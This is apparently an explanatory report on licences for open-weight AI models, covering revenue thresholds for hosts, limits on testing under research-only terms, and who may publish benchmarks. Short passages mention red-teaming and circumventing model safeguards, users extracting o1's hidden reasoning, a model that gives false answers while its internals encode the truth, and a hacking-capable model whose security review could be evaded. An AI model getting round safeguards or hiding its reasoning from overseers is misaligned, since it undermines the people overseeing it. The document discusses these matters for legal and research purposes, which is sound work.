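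Accounts of the licence differ on whose revenue decides whether a host or the maker of an AI Work Assistant needs Alibaba's agreement. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* and the news site Forkast both describe the threshold as aggregate revenue of more than $50 million in any consecutive 12 months. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* instead mentions services "built on Qwen3.8-Max with revenue over $50 million annually", which seems to count only the service's own revenue. The first reading is safer because it matches Huxiu's report that affiliates' revenue counts, and K3's clause works that way too. The naming duty has the same two thresholds as K3's.

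Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the experimental preview, comes under the Qwen Community License 1.0, which has no revenue threshold. According to the text that a user posted on Qwen's Hugging Face page, any company that conducts either kind of business, or has an affiliate that does, must get a licence before using the model commercially, even if that business doesn't use Qwen. For example, two students who sell a coding plug-in based on another developer's model would need Alibaba's permission to use Flash-Next in a separate commercial app.

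The text also limits "AI Work Assistant" to independent products. An assistant that is one feature of a product with a different main purpose doesn't count, so a chat window inside accounting software is probably fine, but the same assistant sold separately probably isn't.

Alibaba's Flash-Next licence defines Model as a Service almost the same way as Moonshot AI's K3 licence, but it excludes only relaying, not embedded end-user products. A museum guide app where visitors can ask anything they like falls outside K3's definition because the model is embedded in a product. Under Flash-Next, the app's maker has to argue that visitors don't have "meaningful control". Flash-Next exempts internal use on the same conditions as K3, but it does not exempt customers of certified partners.

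### GLM-5.3, and the smaller model with a similar name

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, moving from the MIT licence to its own. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote the new clause, which has the same structure as Moonshot AI's but a threshold of $10 billion. A company above it must "pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. As the Italian technology firm noze describes the licence file in *GLM-5.3*, the definition of Model as a Service and both exclusions also match K3's. noze mentions no exemption for internal use and no naming duty.

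Cloudflare hosts GLM-5.3 and doesn't need a review because its yearly revenue is well under $10 billion. The clause counts the whole group's revenue, so a telephone company or carmaker with $40 billion in sales is over the threshold even if its hosting arm is small. noze's conclusion that the licence works like MIT for anyone who isn't a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company) is therefore nearly right, but it leaves out companies like these.

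GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate model with 320 billion parameters, has the plain MIT licence, so anyone may host it. People confuse it with GLM-5.3, and inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Laurent (2026), in *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*, reports that the code repository for GLM-5.3 is under Apache 2.0, and quotes a tracking site that lists GLM-5.3 as "proprietary" and "API-only", although its weights are public. Nvidia's catalogue page, *GLM-5.3 Flash*, puts downloads of Flash from Nvidia under the company's own agreement and lists MIT as additional information. A host has to match the licence to the exact file it downloads. By noze's count, Flash had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, against 94,403 for GLM-5.3.

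### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026 and calls the model "fully open-weight". The licence reportedly has no revenue threshold. A large host should confirm this in the licence file, because Mistral described Devstral 2's terms loosely.

Amazon (2026) used almost the same phrase, "fully open-weights", for Ergo on 1 December. Its *LICENSE.md* is a custom licence, labelled "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license" on Hugging Face, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions "license tradeoffs" for businesses. The revenue threshold is reportedly $20 million, but as with the other licences that use this figure, its effect depends on whose revenue counts and over what period. Amazon runs one of the largest hosting businesses in the world, so a limit on rival hosts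 would be the least surprising restriction.

| Model and date | Who needs the developer's consent | Threshold | Form of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Groups with a hosting business | $20 million group revenue over 12 months | Agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Groups with a hosting or AI Work Assistant business | $50 million group revenue over 12 months | Licence |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | Groups with a hosting or AI Work Assistant business | None, so all of them | Licence |
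| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Groups with a hosting business | $10 billion group revenue over 12 months | Security review |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | Nobody | None | None |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Reportedly nobody | None | None |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Companies above the threshold, perhaps only hosts | Reportedly $20 million | Check the licence file |

### "Meaningful control" and "affiliates"

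The hosting clauses depend on two expressions that the developers left open.

A customer has "meaningful control" if they can control any one of the inputs, the parameters or the training data. Everyone who types into a chatbot controls its input to some extent, so the distinction between a chatbot and an API depends on the word "meaningful". "Parameters" is also ambiguous. It can mean settings such as randomness, which many products let users change, or the model's weights, which almost none let them change.

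Selling raw API access is Model as a Service, but a button that summarises a parcel's delivery history isn't, because the user controls nothing. Products between these are harder to classify, such as a general chat app, where the user can ask for anything but the company writes the hidden instructions, or a website where customers build their own assistants by writing instructions and uploading documents. The website is probably Model as a Service, even though nobody would call it an API, because its customers control about as much through a form as API customers do. The general chat app is a closer call. K3's exclusion requires the model to be embedded in "specific features", and an app that accepts any request is not very specific.

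Relaying has a similar grey area. A gateway that passes a request on unchanged is relaying, but it is less clear whether this is still "mere" relaying if the gateway stores answers for reuse, blocks some prompts or adds its own instructions.

"Affiliates" normally means companies under common control, but neither the K3 nor the Flash-Next licence defines the word. Brand and Lambert found the same gap in GLM-5.3's English text. The Chinese text uses 关联方, which Chinese law defines, so the two versions could differ in meaning. Brand and Lambert think the uncertainty discourages adoption, especially when there are good alternatives. A definition can be short. Apache 2.0 takes two sentences to group companies under common control and count ownership of half the shares as control.

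Without a definition, a start-up can't always tell what counts as its own revenue under the licence. Suppose an investment fund owns 55% of a small host and 60% of a furniture maker with annual revenue of $45 million. Under a test like Apache's, the two companies are affiliates, and the furniture maker's revenue puts the host over K3's threshold. If the fund owned 25% of the host, the answer would depend on whether influence counts as well as control. Many start-ups have investors of this kind.

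### What GLM-5.3's security review could check

Z.ai determines the scope and method of the review, and the clause requires only that it do so "reasonably". The clause lists no criteria, so a host can't prepare for the review by reading the licence.

The model's history suggests that Z.ai worries about its hacking ability. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected" during the last stage of training. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within the two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks for safety evaluation and hardening. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary measures with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting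 flaws.

A review with this purpose would probably look at how the host screens customers, whether it can spot someone using the model to attack a network, and how fast it cuts them off. It might also look at the service's filters. It would have no reason to check how well the host guards the weights, since anyone can download them.

The review would miss most of the risk, though. It doesn't apply to hosts below $10 billion, to companies that build the model into a product and have no hosting business, or to anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines. A hacker who wanted to avoid monitoring would choose one of these routes. The companies that need a review are mostly those with the largest security teams.

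There is a case for checking the giant clouds anyway, because a few of them could end up serving most of the model's business customers. But if safety were the only aim, a threshold based on how many people use the host's GLM-5.3 service would make more sense than one based on the group's total revenue. The clause also gives Z.ai some bargaining power over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which may be part of its purpose. The word "reasonably" would make it hard for Z.ai to fail a host simply for refusing to share revenue. Z.ai could more easily delay a host, because the clause sets no deadline for the review and doesn't settle how long a pass lasts.

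### Four companies under the same licences

Four invented companies want to use these models. Tern is a hosting start-up with $19 million in revenue over the past year and no affiliates. Halden is a cloud group with $30 billion in annual revenue, and hosting language models is one of its businesses. Quill sells a coding assistant that brings in $25 million a month, and it doesn't sell API access. The fourth company is a bank that wants a model for its own staff.

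| Model | Tern (host) | Halden (cloud group) | Quill (coding assistant) | Bank (internal use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Free | Agreement needed | Free, with label | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |
| GLM-5.3 | Free | Security review | Free | Free |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Free | Free | Free | Free |
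| Mistral Large 4 | Free, if there is no threshold | Free, if there is no threshold | Free, if there is no threshold | Free, if there is no threshold |
| Amazon Ergo | Free if the threshold is yearly | Permission probably needed | Depends on what the threshold covers | Free if only hosts are restricted |

Tern can host K3 today, but it will need an agreement once its revenue grows by a little over 5%. It would be wise for Tern to approach Moonshot AI now, while it can still turn down a deal. If the talks fail, Tern can move its customers to GLM-5.3, which wouldn't require a review until Tern had grown five-hundredfold. Flash-Next is the only model in the table that Tern clearly can't host without permission at its current size.

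Halden needs Moonshot AI's agreement for every commercial use of K3, including in its photo storage app. Without that agreement, its staff can still use K3 internally, and its products can call K3 through Moonshot AI or a certified partner. It can probably also rent plain servers to Tern to host K3 on, because Tern, not Halden, would be giving customers access to the model. This argument would be weaker if Halden offered a button that set up K3 on those servers for the customer. With GLM-5.3, Halden has to submit to a review. If noze's account is complete, it may have to do so even before its own staff use the model, depending on whether staff use counts as a "commercial purpose".

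Quill's position varies the most. The K3 licence treats a coding assistant as a model embedded in a harness, so Quill doesn't count as a hosting business. It only has to display the model's name, because it earns more than $20 million a month. It wouldn't have to do that if it bought K3 from Moonshot AI. Alibaba's licences list coding assistants as a restricted product, so Quill needs a licence for both Qwen models.

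Quill should think carefully before it adds an API. If it earned $50,000 a year by letting other toolmakers call its models directly, it would be operating a Model as a Service business. Because its group revenue of $300 million is far over K3's threshold, it would then need an agreement to keep using K3 in the assistant.

The bank's case is the simplest. It has no hosting business, so none of the hosting clauses apply to it, and it doesn't need the exemption for internal use. Ergo's terms need checking, since a threshold on company revenue like Devstral 2's would exclude the bank entirely. The naming duty could matter if the bank later lets K3 answer customers in its mobile app. That use would no longer be internal, and a large bank's app could well pass one of the thresholds, in which case the app would have to display "Kimi K3".

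Many banks run their computers through a separate subsidiary. If that subsidiary hosts K3 and the bank's other companies use it through an API, whether this is Model as a Service depends on whether sister companies are "third parties". The sensible reading is that they aren't, because the licence adds their revenue together as if they were one company. But Moonshot AI didn't write that down, so a bank with a cautious legal department may want to email the address at the bottom of the licence before doing this.

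## How far can a company test a model whose licence forbids commercial use?

Some developers publish their weights under a research-only licence, which forbids commercial use unless the developer grants separate permission. A company that might pay for that permission will want to try the model first, and the licences differ on how much testing they allow. Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes image models, expressly lets businesses test its FLUX models. Mistral AI's Research License forbids even a proof of concept if the purpose is to make money.

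### What the licences allow

Mistral AI introduced its Non-Production License in May 2024 with Codestral, a model that writes code. Willison (2024) calls the licence "extremely restrictive" and quotes its main clause, which allows use for "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". A non-production environment is a setting separate from the company's live business, such as a test server that no customer can reach. The licence also forbids supplying the model to others in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

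ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, reports that Codestral's licence also bans "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". Read literally, this would cancel the permission to test, because a company can only test a model through its employees. The sensible reading is that employees may examine Codestral but may not use it to do their jobs. A programmer at a games studio could give it fifty old coding problems and score the answers, but couldn't ask it to fix a bug in a game the studio is developing.

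The Research License is stricter. In October 2025 Mistral AI's *Model weights* listed Ministral 8B, Pixtral Large and the then-current Mistral Large under it. The licence requires the use to be research and "not directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". Its examples of what doesn't qualify include employees' "daily tasks" and any testing meant to generate revenue. A retailer's benchmark may fall outside the revenue example because it earns nothing, but using it to choose software for the business still connects it to business operations. Even a corporate laboratory that only wanted to publish a paper would have difficulty complying, since research is its staff's daily task.

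Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, from 2024, takes nearly the opposite approach. It permits "commercial or for-profit entities" to do testing, evaluation and non-commercial research in a non-production environment. The company must not receive payment, even indirectly, from using the model. The permission also excludes revenue-generating activity, anything that affects end users, and training other models for commercial use.

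NVIDIA's licence for Prismer, a model that handles images and text, limits use to non-commercial purposes, which it defines as "research or evaluation purposes only". Mitchell, in *NVIDIA Prismer License*, thinks this might be the shortest definition in any licence that defines the term, and finds it surprisingly narrow because it leaves out education, charity and private entertainment. The Qwen Research License, which Alibaba applied to Qwen2.5-3B in September 2024, defines "non-commercial" in the same five words.

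The oldest text of the group, *Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 International Public License* (CC BY-NC), was designed for works like photographs and articles. The Canadian developer Cohere applied it to Command R+, a language model from 2024, and added an acceptable use policy. The licence has no exemption for testing, so whether a company may test the model depends on whether that use is "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". MiniMax borrowed part of this phrase for M2.7.

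| Licence | Example model | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Non-Production | Codestral (May 2024) | "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes" |
| Mistral Research | Pixtral Large (2024) | "not directly or indirectly connected" to business |
| FLUX Non-Commercial | FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | "in a non-production environment" |
| NVIDIA's Prismer licence | Prismer (2023) | "research or evaluation purposes only" |
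| Qwen Research | Qwen2.5-3B (September 2024) | "research or evaluation purposes only" |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Command R+ (2024) | "primarily intended for" commercial advantage |

### What separates a test from a use

"Non-commercial" describes the purpose of a use, "non-production" describes its setting, and "evaluation" means running a model to find out how good it is. An engineer who benchmarks a model on an offline machine is evaluating it in a non-production setting, but the purpose is arguably commercial, since the company wants a better tool to earn more. The FLUX, Prismer and Qwen licences avoid this problem by counting evaluation as non-commercial, but CC BY-NC leaves the question open. A company could argue that a benchmark gives it only knowledge, and a licensor such as Cohere could answer that the knowledge is for a business decision. Both arguments are plausible, so a cautious company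 would ask Cohere before benchmarking its models.

The user's identity matters most under Mistral AI's Research License. An engineer may study Pixtral Large at home out of curiosity, but running the same experiment at work breaches the licence. The home experiment probably becomes a breach too if the engineer reports the results to their employer. Compliance with CC BY-NC depends on the use, so a company can comply with it and even a charity can breach it.

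The FLUX licence forbids uses that involve or affect "end users", but none of the six licences bans testing on real data as such. A furniture company can therefore run a FLUX-style model on last year's customer letters without affecting anybody who wrote one. It still has to handle the letters lawfully, because the FLUX licence also forbids any use that violates privacy law, including the EU's data protection regulation, and ends automatically on any breach. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that a company which runs a model itself is also responsible for securing the data.

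The rules on outputs are the hardest to follow. Mistral AI's Research License disclaims ownership of whatever the model produces but still limits it to research purposes. Codestral's licence also bans commercial use of its outputs, according to ETCentric. One clause of the FLUX licence lets users exploit outputs "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)" unless another clause forbids it, and another clause forbids the commercial use of "any data produced by" the model. A picture is data, so on a strict reading the second clause cancels the first clause's permission for commercial use.

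In the Hugging Face discussion *Commercial?*, MichaelBarryUK asked Black Forest Labs how to read its licence on commercial use, and guessed that selling the images is fine but selling the model as a service isn't. The company pointed to the licence and closed the discussion. The guess is probably right, because the first clause would otherwise have no effect.

A later edit to the licence supports this. The 2024 text withdrew permission from anyone who received payment from the model "or its output", and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* omits "or its output". The user must still run the model for a non-commercial purpose, so a hobbyist who later sells a picture is in a much better position than an advertising agency that makes one to order.

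Version 2.1 of the licence, which comes with FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, also adds a rule that testers must either filter for unlawful or infringing content or review the outputs before showing them to anyone, even in private. The licence forbids surveillance uses, "including any research or development relating to surveillance", so a security company can't test the model for that purpose, even offline.

### One company, five stages

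Brask, an invented mail-order furniture company, wants a model that drafts replies to customer complaints. Suppose it finds a suitable model under each of the six licences. (In reality FLUX makes pictures and Codestral writes code, so the example borrows their terms and not their abilities.) Brask plans to choose in five stages:

1. **Desk benchmark.** An engineer runs public test questions on an offline machine.
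2. **Historical data.** The engineer has the model answer 2,000 old letters and compares the results with what staff wrote at the time.
3. **Staff pilot.** Twelve complaint handlers get drafts from the model for four weeks, correct them and send them out.
4. **Customer trial.** The model answers 200 customers directly.
5. **Production.** The model answers everyone.

| Licence terms | Desk benchmark | Historical data | Staff pilot | Customer trial | Production |
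|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Non-Production | Free | Free | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| Mistral Research | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| FLUX Non-Commercial | Free | Free | Permission needed, unless staff discard the drafts | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| Prismer and Qwen Research | Free | Free | Unclear | Probably needed | Permission needed |
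| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |

The licences require almost the same things in the first two stages, though the stages differ a lot in how much Brask learns. The one complication is that if Brask fine-tunes the model on its old letters, the same limits apply to the derivative model. NVIDIA's licence says a derivative may only be "used or intended for use" non-commercially, a phrase Mitchell notes is unusual. Read literally, it would put Brask in breach as soon as it made a fine-tuned version that it hoped to put into production, even if it planned to buy a commercial licence first. NVIDIA probably didn't mean that, but Brask could avoid the question by testing the unmodified model.

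The staff pilot raises a different problem under each licence. The Non-Production License forbids the handlers from doing their ordinary work with the model, while the problem under the FLUX terms is that customers receive the letters. Brask could avoid both problems by having the handlers write their own replies as usual, then grade the model's drafts and delete them. That seems to fit the FLUX licence, and also the Non-Production License if grading drafts counts as testing rather than daily work. It also costs Brask more, because the handlers do the grading on top of their usual work.

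The Prismer and Qwen licences contain no rule about environments, so Brask can argue that a live pilot is an evaluation. The word "only" weakens this argument, because the letters are also used for Brask's daily work. Much would depend on how Brask runs the pilot. Four weeks with a scoring sheet and a decision at the end looks like evaluation, but if the handlers are still using the model in month seven and nobody is collecting scores, that is ordinary use.

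The argument that Brask is only evaluating the model becomes weak at the customer trial, because the company is answering real complaints from people who paid for its furniture. It doesn't help that there are only 200 replies, or that they are free, since the Non-Production License expressly rules out "free of charge" as an excuse.

Brask needs a paid licence or a different model by the time it reaches production, and it should find out the price long before then. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]* reported that commercial licences for that model, a 12-billion-parameter image model from June 2025, started at $999 a month. Mistral AI's Research License gives no price and leaves the decision to grant a commercial licence to the company's "sole discretion". Brask could pass the first four stages and then find that it can't afford a licence for the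 fifth, or that its request gets no reply.

Mistral AI released its coding model Devstral 2 under a "Modified MIT License" that bars companies above a revenue threshold from using the model, even for testing. A large retailer is therefore freer to test a FLUX model with an openly non-commercial licence than Devstral 2.

### Why developers allow tests and forbid production

When Mistral AI (2024) launched the Non-Production License, it said it was happy to see partners "build high-margin products with our models", but that their success sometimes failed to contribute to its own research and independence. It promised to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the card for a November 2025 model, gives a different reason. The company approved the non-commercial release "to support third-party research and development".

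Both reasons resemble those for offering a free sample. Testers find faults, write tools for the model and sometimes become customers, and this costs the developer almost nothing once the weights are out. Companies that use the model in production are the ones with money to pay for it. They are also easier to catch, since Black Forest Labs might notice an online shop full of FLUX pictures but not a benchmark on an offline machine. Because testing is hard to detect, a ban on it, like the one in Mistral AI's Research License, mostly affects companies that read licences carefully.

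The objection is that a buyer can't judge a model without a realistic trial. Brask can use its old letters to check whether the model's replies resemble what staff wrote, but not whether those replies would have calmed customers or made them angrier, because no customer ever saw them. A benchmark also can't show whether the handlers will trust the drafts or ignore them. The stages that would answer these questions are the ones for which Brask most often needs permission, so it has to negotiate a price before it knows what the model is worth to it.

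A developer could reply that this is what a paid licence is for, and that $999 for one month is cheap compared with four weeks of twelve people's time. That's a good answer if the developer publishes a price, but a poor one if a small company has to fill in a contact form and may not get a reply. The developer could also point out that a free customer trial is hard to distinguish from free production use. A bank could use a model for 5% of its customers for years and call it a trial.

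A deadline would deal with that problem. The PolyForm Free Trial licence, a standard licence for ordinary software, lets a company evaluate a program for fewer than 32 consecutive days. None of the six model licences has a time limit. It seems reasonable to require permission before a company uses a model to serve customers, since they can be harmed and the company profits from serving them. The case for restricting a short staff pilot is much weaker. The developer would lose a month's fee at most, and a company whose staff already like the model is more likely to buy it.

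For now, companies usually run a realistic trial by paying for the hosted version. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* explains that every image from its API comes with full commercial rights at no extra charge, so an online shop could show FLUX pictures to 200 customers and pay only for those pictures. The same page lists FLUX.2 [klein] 4B as Apache-licensed, so a company could try that smaller model in production for free. A hosted trial would be harder for Brask, because it would send customers' complaints to another company, and Brask may have wanted open weights to keep those letters in-house.

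A company that takes too long over its tests may also find itself evaluating downloaded weights that the developer has already replaced. Mistral AI, for example, released the first Codestral in May 2024 and retired it in June 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2024).

### Research at universities

These licences are meant to help academic researchers, and mostly they do. Mistral AI's Research License covers "personal, scientific or academic research" as long as it has no commercial connection. That condition could exclude a doctoral student funded by a car maker, since the work is at least indirectly connected to the car maker's business. MiniMax M2.7's licence, in the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB, expressly includes academic institutions among its free users.

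The FLUX licence fits universities badly. It permits three kinds of use. Individuals may do research that is not connected to their "employment responsibilities", businesses may test the model, and charities may use it for charitable purposes or evaluation. A professor's research is part of the job, so the provision for individuals doesn't obviously apply. Many private universities are charities, but a state university may be neither a business nor a charity. Black Forest Labs plainly wants researchers to use its models and seems unlikely to object. The gap is probably an oversight, but a university's legal office could still hold up a project over it.

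A single study can also involve several sets of terms. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined whether a simple classifier can tell from a model's internal activity what the true answer is when the model gives a false one. The work, done at the University of Waterloo, used seven models:

| Model | Terms |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's community licence, with the 700 million user threshold |
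| Gemma-2-9B | Google's own terms, with a list of forbidden uses |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen Research License |

All of these terms allow academic research, so Jayabahu didn't need anyone's permission. A company turning the method into a product for monitoring AI systems could repeat the experiments on all seven models as an evaluation, but it would have to leave Qwen2.5-3B out of the product or get a licence from Alibaba. Someone who checked the terms of Qwen2.5-7B and assumed they covered the whole family would miss this, because Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the four Qwen models in the study, has stricter terms than the other three.

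## Who may benchmark a released model and publish the results?

None of the main open-weight licences bans evaluators from publishing their results, so anyone can download Kimi K3, test it and publish an unfavourable report without asking Moonshot AI. Makers of commercial software, by contrast, have long used contracts to prevent such publication. Some open-weight licences do restrict certain evaluators or kinds of test, though, and closed models come with more obstacles.

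### Where benchmark-publication bans come from

The database industry calls a term that forbids publishing performance results without the supplier's consent a DeWitt clause. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues designed a benchmark, tested several databases with it and published the results. Oracle's was very slow. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt said that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, called the department chair and demanded that the university fire him. The university refused. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks, and most of its competitors copied the ban, though IBM had not done so by 2002.

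These bans usually let customers run tests but not publish the results. A user on Google's developer forum read the company's cloud terms this way for its Spanner database (*DeWitt Clause*). Academics often got around the bans by hiding the products' names, which Databricks (2021) gives as a main reason so many published comparisons feature anonymous systems. Hiding the names protects the academics, but the results then don't help anyone choose a database.

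Suppliers argue that benchmarking is hard and that competitors do it dishonestly, for example by tuning their own product and leaving the other on its default settings. This does happen, but the ban also stops careful testers, and a supplier that can see the results before it consents will mostly approve favorable ones.

Some companies allow benchmarks on reciprocal terms, which is better than banning them. Databricks dropped its ban in November 2021, shortly after publishing a record result for itself and a poor one for its rival Snowflake. Its new terms let anyone publish a benchmark of Databricks if they let Databricks benchmark their products in return. Amazon's cloud terms have a similar condition and also require publishers to disclose whatever others need to repeat the test. Cube, a data software company, notes that suppliers copy each other in both adopting and dropping bans, since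 a company without a ban feels exposed when its rivals have one. Many cloud companies still restrict comparative benchmarks, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*.

Judges have rarely ruled on these bans. In the best-known case, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, which owned the McAfee antivirus software, for telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The company had objected when the magazine *Network World* published an unflattering review of its firewall. In 2003 a state judge ordered the company to stop using the wording. The judge found it deceptive, partly because it presented the ban as one of the company's "rules and regulations", which could sound like government rules. The case didn't settle whether a plainly worded ban in a negotiated contract would be enforceable. The Consumer Review Fairness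 Act, a US law from 2016, voids standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, but it doesn't obviously protect business customers.

### What the open-weight licences contain

The full Kimi K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's hub page *Kimi-K3*, has five clauses, none of which mentions tests, benchmarks or publishing results. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have no such term either, nor do the licences for Kimi K2, Devstral 2, MiniMax M3 and Llama 3.2. Accounts of the terms for Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo also mention none. Research-only licences restrict the purpose of a test but not the publication of its results.

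Cube points out that an open-source licence can't contain a benchmark ban, which explains why MIT and Apache 2.0 don't have one. The K3 and Llama licences aren't open source, so their developers could have added a ban, but they probably didn't want to. Most people hear of an open-weight model through its high place in the rankings, and a developer that banned benchmarks would look as if it had something to hide. It would also have trouble enforcing the ban.

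An evaluator should still check the terms of the software that runs the model. Nvidia has put bans on publishing benchmark results in the licences for some of its software kits, and a tester could agree to those terms without reading them.

### Terms that catch some evaluators

Suppose a testing firm publishes a free ranking of models and sells detailed reports to banks. Whether it may test a model under a research-only licence depends on the licence's wording. The FLUX licence doesn't let companies receive payment, even indirectly, from using the model, so the firm would need permission to write a report for a client. Under Mistral AI's Research License, it couldn't even produce the free ranking, because testing models is its employees' daily work. The Qwen Research License suits the firm much better because it allows evaluation, including paid evaluation. Under CC BY-NC, it is arguable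 whether the firm could publish the free ranking, because the ranking advertises the paid reports.

If Pell went ahead without permission, running the model would be the breach. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as scores, so a newspaper that reprinted Pell's ranking would have done nothing wrong, and the developer would have a complaint only against Pell.

Devstral 2's revenue threshold prevents large companies from benchmarking the weights without Mistral AI's consent. Amazon, for example, couldn't have run them for a comparison with its own models. For large companies, the threshold has almost the same effect as a DeWitt clause, although Mistral AI was probably thinking about sales, not benchmarks.

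Safety testers have a different problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports that Ergo's licence forbids deliberately getting around the model's safeguards and using the model to reconstruct its training data. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, does the first for a living. A privacy researcher who wants to know whether Ergo memorised anyone's medical records has to attempt the second. Llama 3.2's acceptable use policy also forbids circumventing safety measures. Amazon and Meta presumably had criminals in mind, and one sentence exempting good-faith testing would fix the problem. (Cornelißen also reports that Ergo's $20 million threshold counts a whole group's revenue over twelve months and applies only to companies that host models for others. A firm like Pell can therefore ignore it.)

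Publishing a model's answers raises more licensing problems than publishing its score. Evaluators often release the answers so that others can check the marking, but anyone who finds them can train a model on them. If Pell released 50,000 answers from a MiniMax model whose licence bans training other models on its outputs, MiniMax could have trouble acting against Pell, which would not have trained anything. It could also have trouble acting against a laboratory that later trained on the answers, because the laboratory might never have accepted the licence. Even so, Pell would be unwise to publish the answers under a licence that allows any use. Pell would clearly breach the ban by training its own automatic marker on the answers, as some evaluators do to save money. Llama 3.2's licence would allow such training on that model's answers, subject to its naming rule.

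Kimi K3's licence limits published answers in a less obvious way, because its exemption for internal use doesn't cover sharing them with third parties. This doesn't affect Pell or a university, which don't need the exemption, but it does affect large cloud companies that host models. Such a company may test K3 privately without an agreement. If it publishes K3's answers next to those of its own model to win customers, it loses the exemption, because it has used K3 for a commercial purpose and shared its outputs. It is less clear whether publishing only the scores would count as sharing outputs, since a score describes the outputs without containing them. The simplest way around this is to buy access from Moonshot AI.

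### Closed models

An outside tester of a closed model has to open an account with the provider and agree to terms that typically forbid reverse engineering, trying to bypass safeguards and using outputs to build competing models. The provider can end the tests by closing the account.

Providers have closed the accounts of people who tested their models, or sent them warnings. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films and found that it would. Midjourney closed his account, then closed the others he opened. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to people who tried to get its o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning, including Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could have trained on it, but Figueroa's work was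 finding security flaws.

If OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to register an evaluator for its strongest hacking models, the evaluator can't measure those models' hacking ability, the ability that worries people most. The same evaluator needs only a server to test GLM-5.3, because its weights are open.

### A safe harbour for evaluators

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that terms meant to deter misuse also deter honest researchers, who have to ask a model for harmful things to find out whether it will provide them. The paper asks AI companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued if they test in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules, such as telling the company about a flaw before publishing it. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

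The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and that they give anyone who loses an account a reason and a chance to appeal. The risk that criminals would claim to be researchers is a fair objection to protecting accounts but a weak one to protecting researchers from lawsuits, since a court can look at what someone did with the results.

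Longpre and colleagues argued that a company that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics. This seems right, and it answers companies that might say they already give selected researchers access. Testers who depend on an invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism.

Companies have since offered researchers some protection from legal action. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some model safety research, though the scope was unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which protects testers only from the companies that adopt it. Companies also pay for reports of successful attacks, but sometimes require testers to keep them secret. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent made testers sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts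 and findings. This amounts to a DeWitt clause for safety flaws, but it is easier to justify because the findings could help someone make a weapon.

In 2024, researchers also asked the US government to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, partly because it thought the obstacles to this research came from the platforms' control over accounts and not from that law.

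Most of this doesn't matter for open weights, because developers have no account to close. The exceptions are the bans on getting around safeguards in the Ergo and Llama licences. Developers would lose almost nothing by offering a safe harbour from these bans, since they can't prevent the tests anyway.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The most influential outside tests of open-weight models come from governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published evaluations of several Chinese models since September 2025.

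| Model | Date | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models on performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models, but often cheaper than similar ones |
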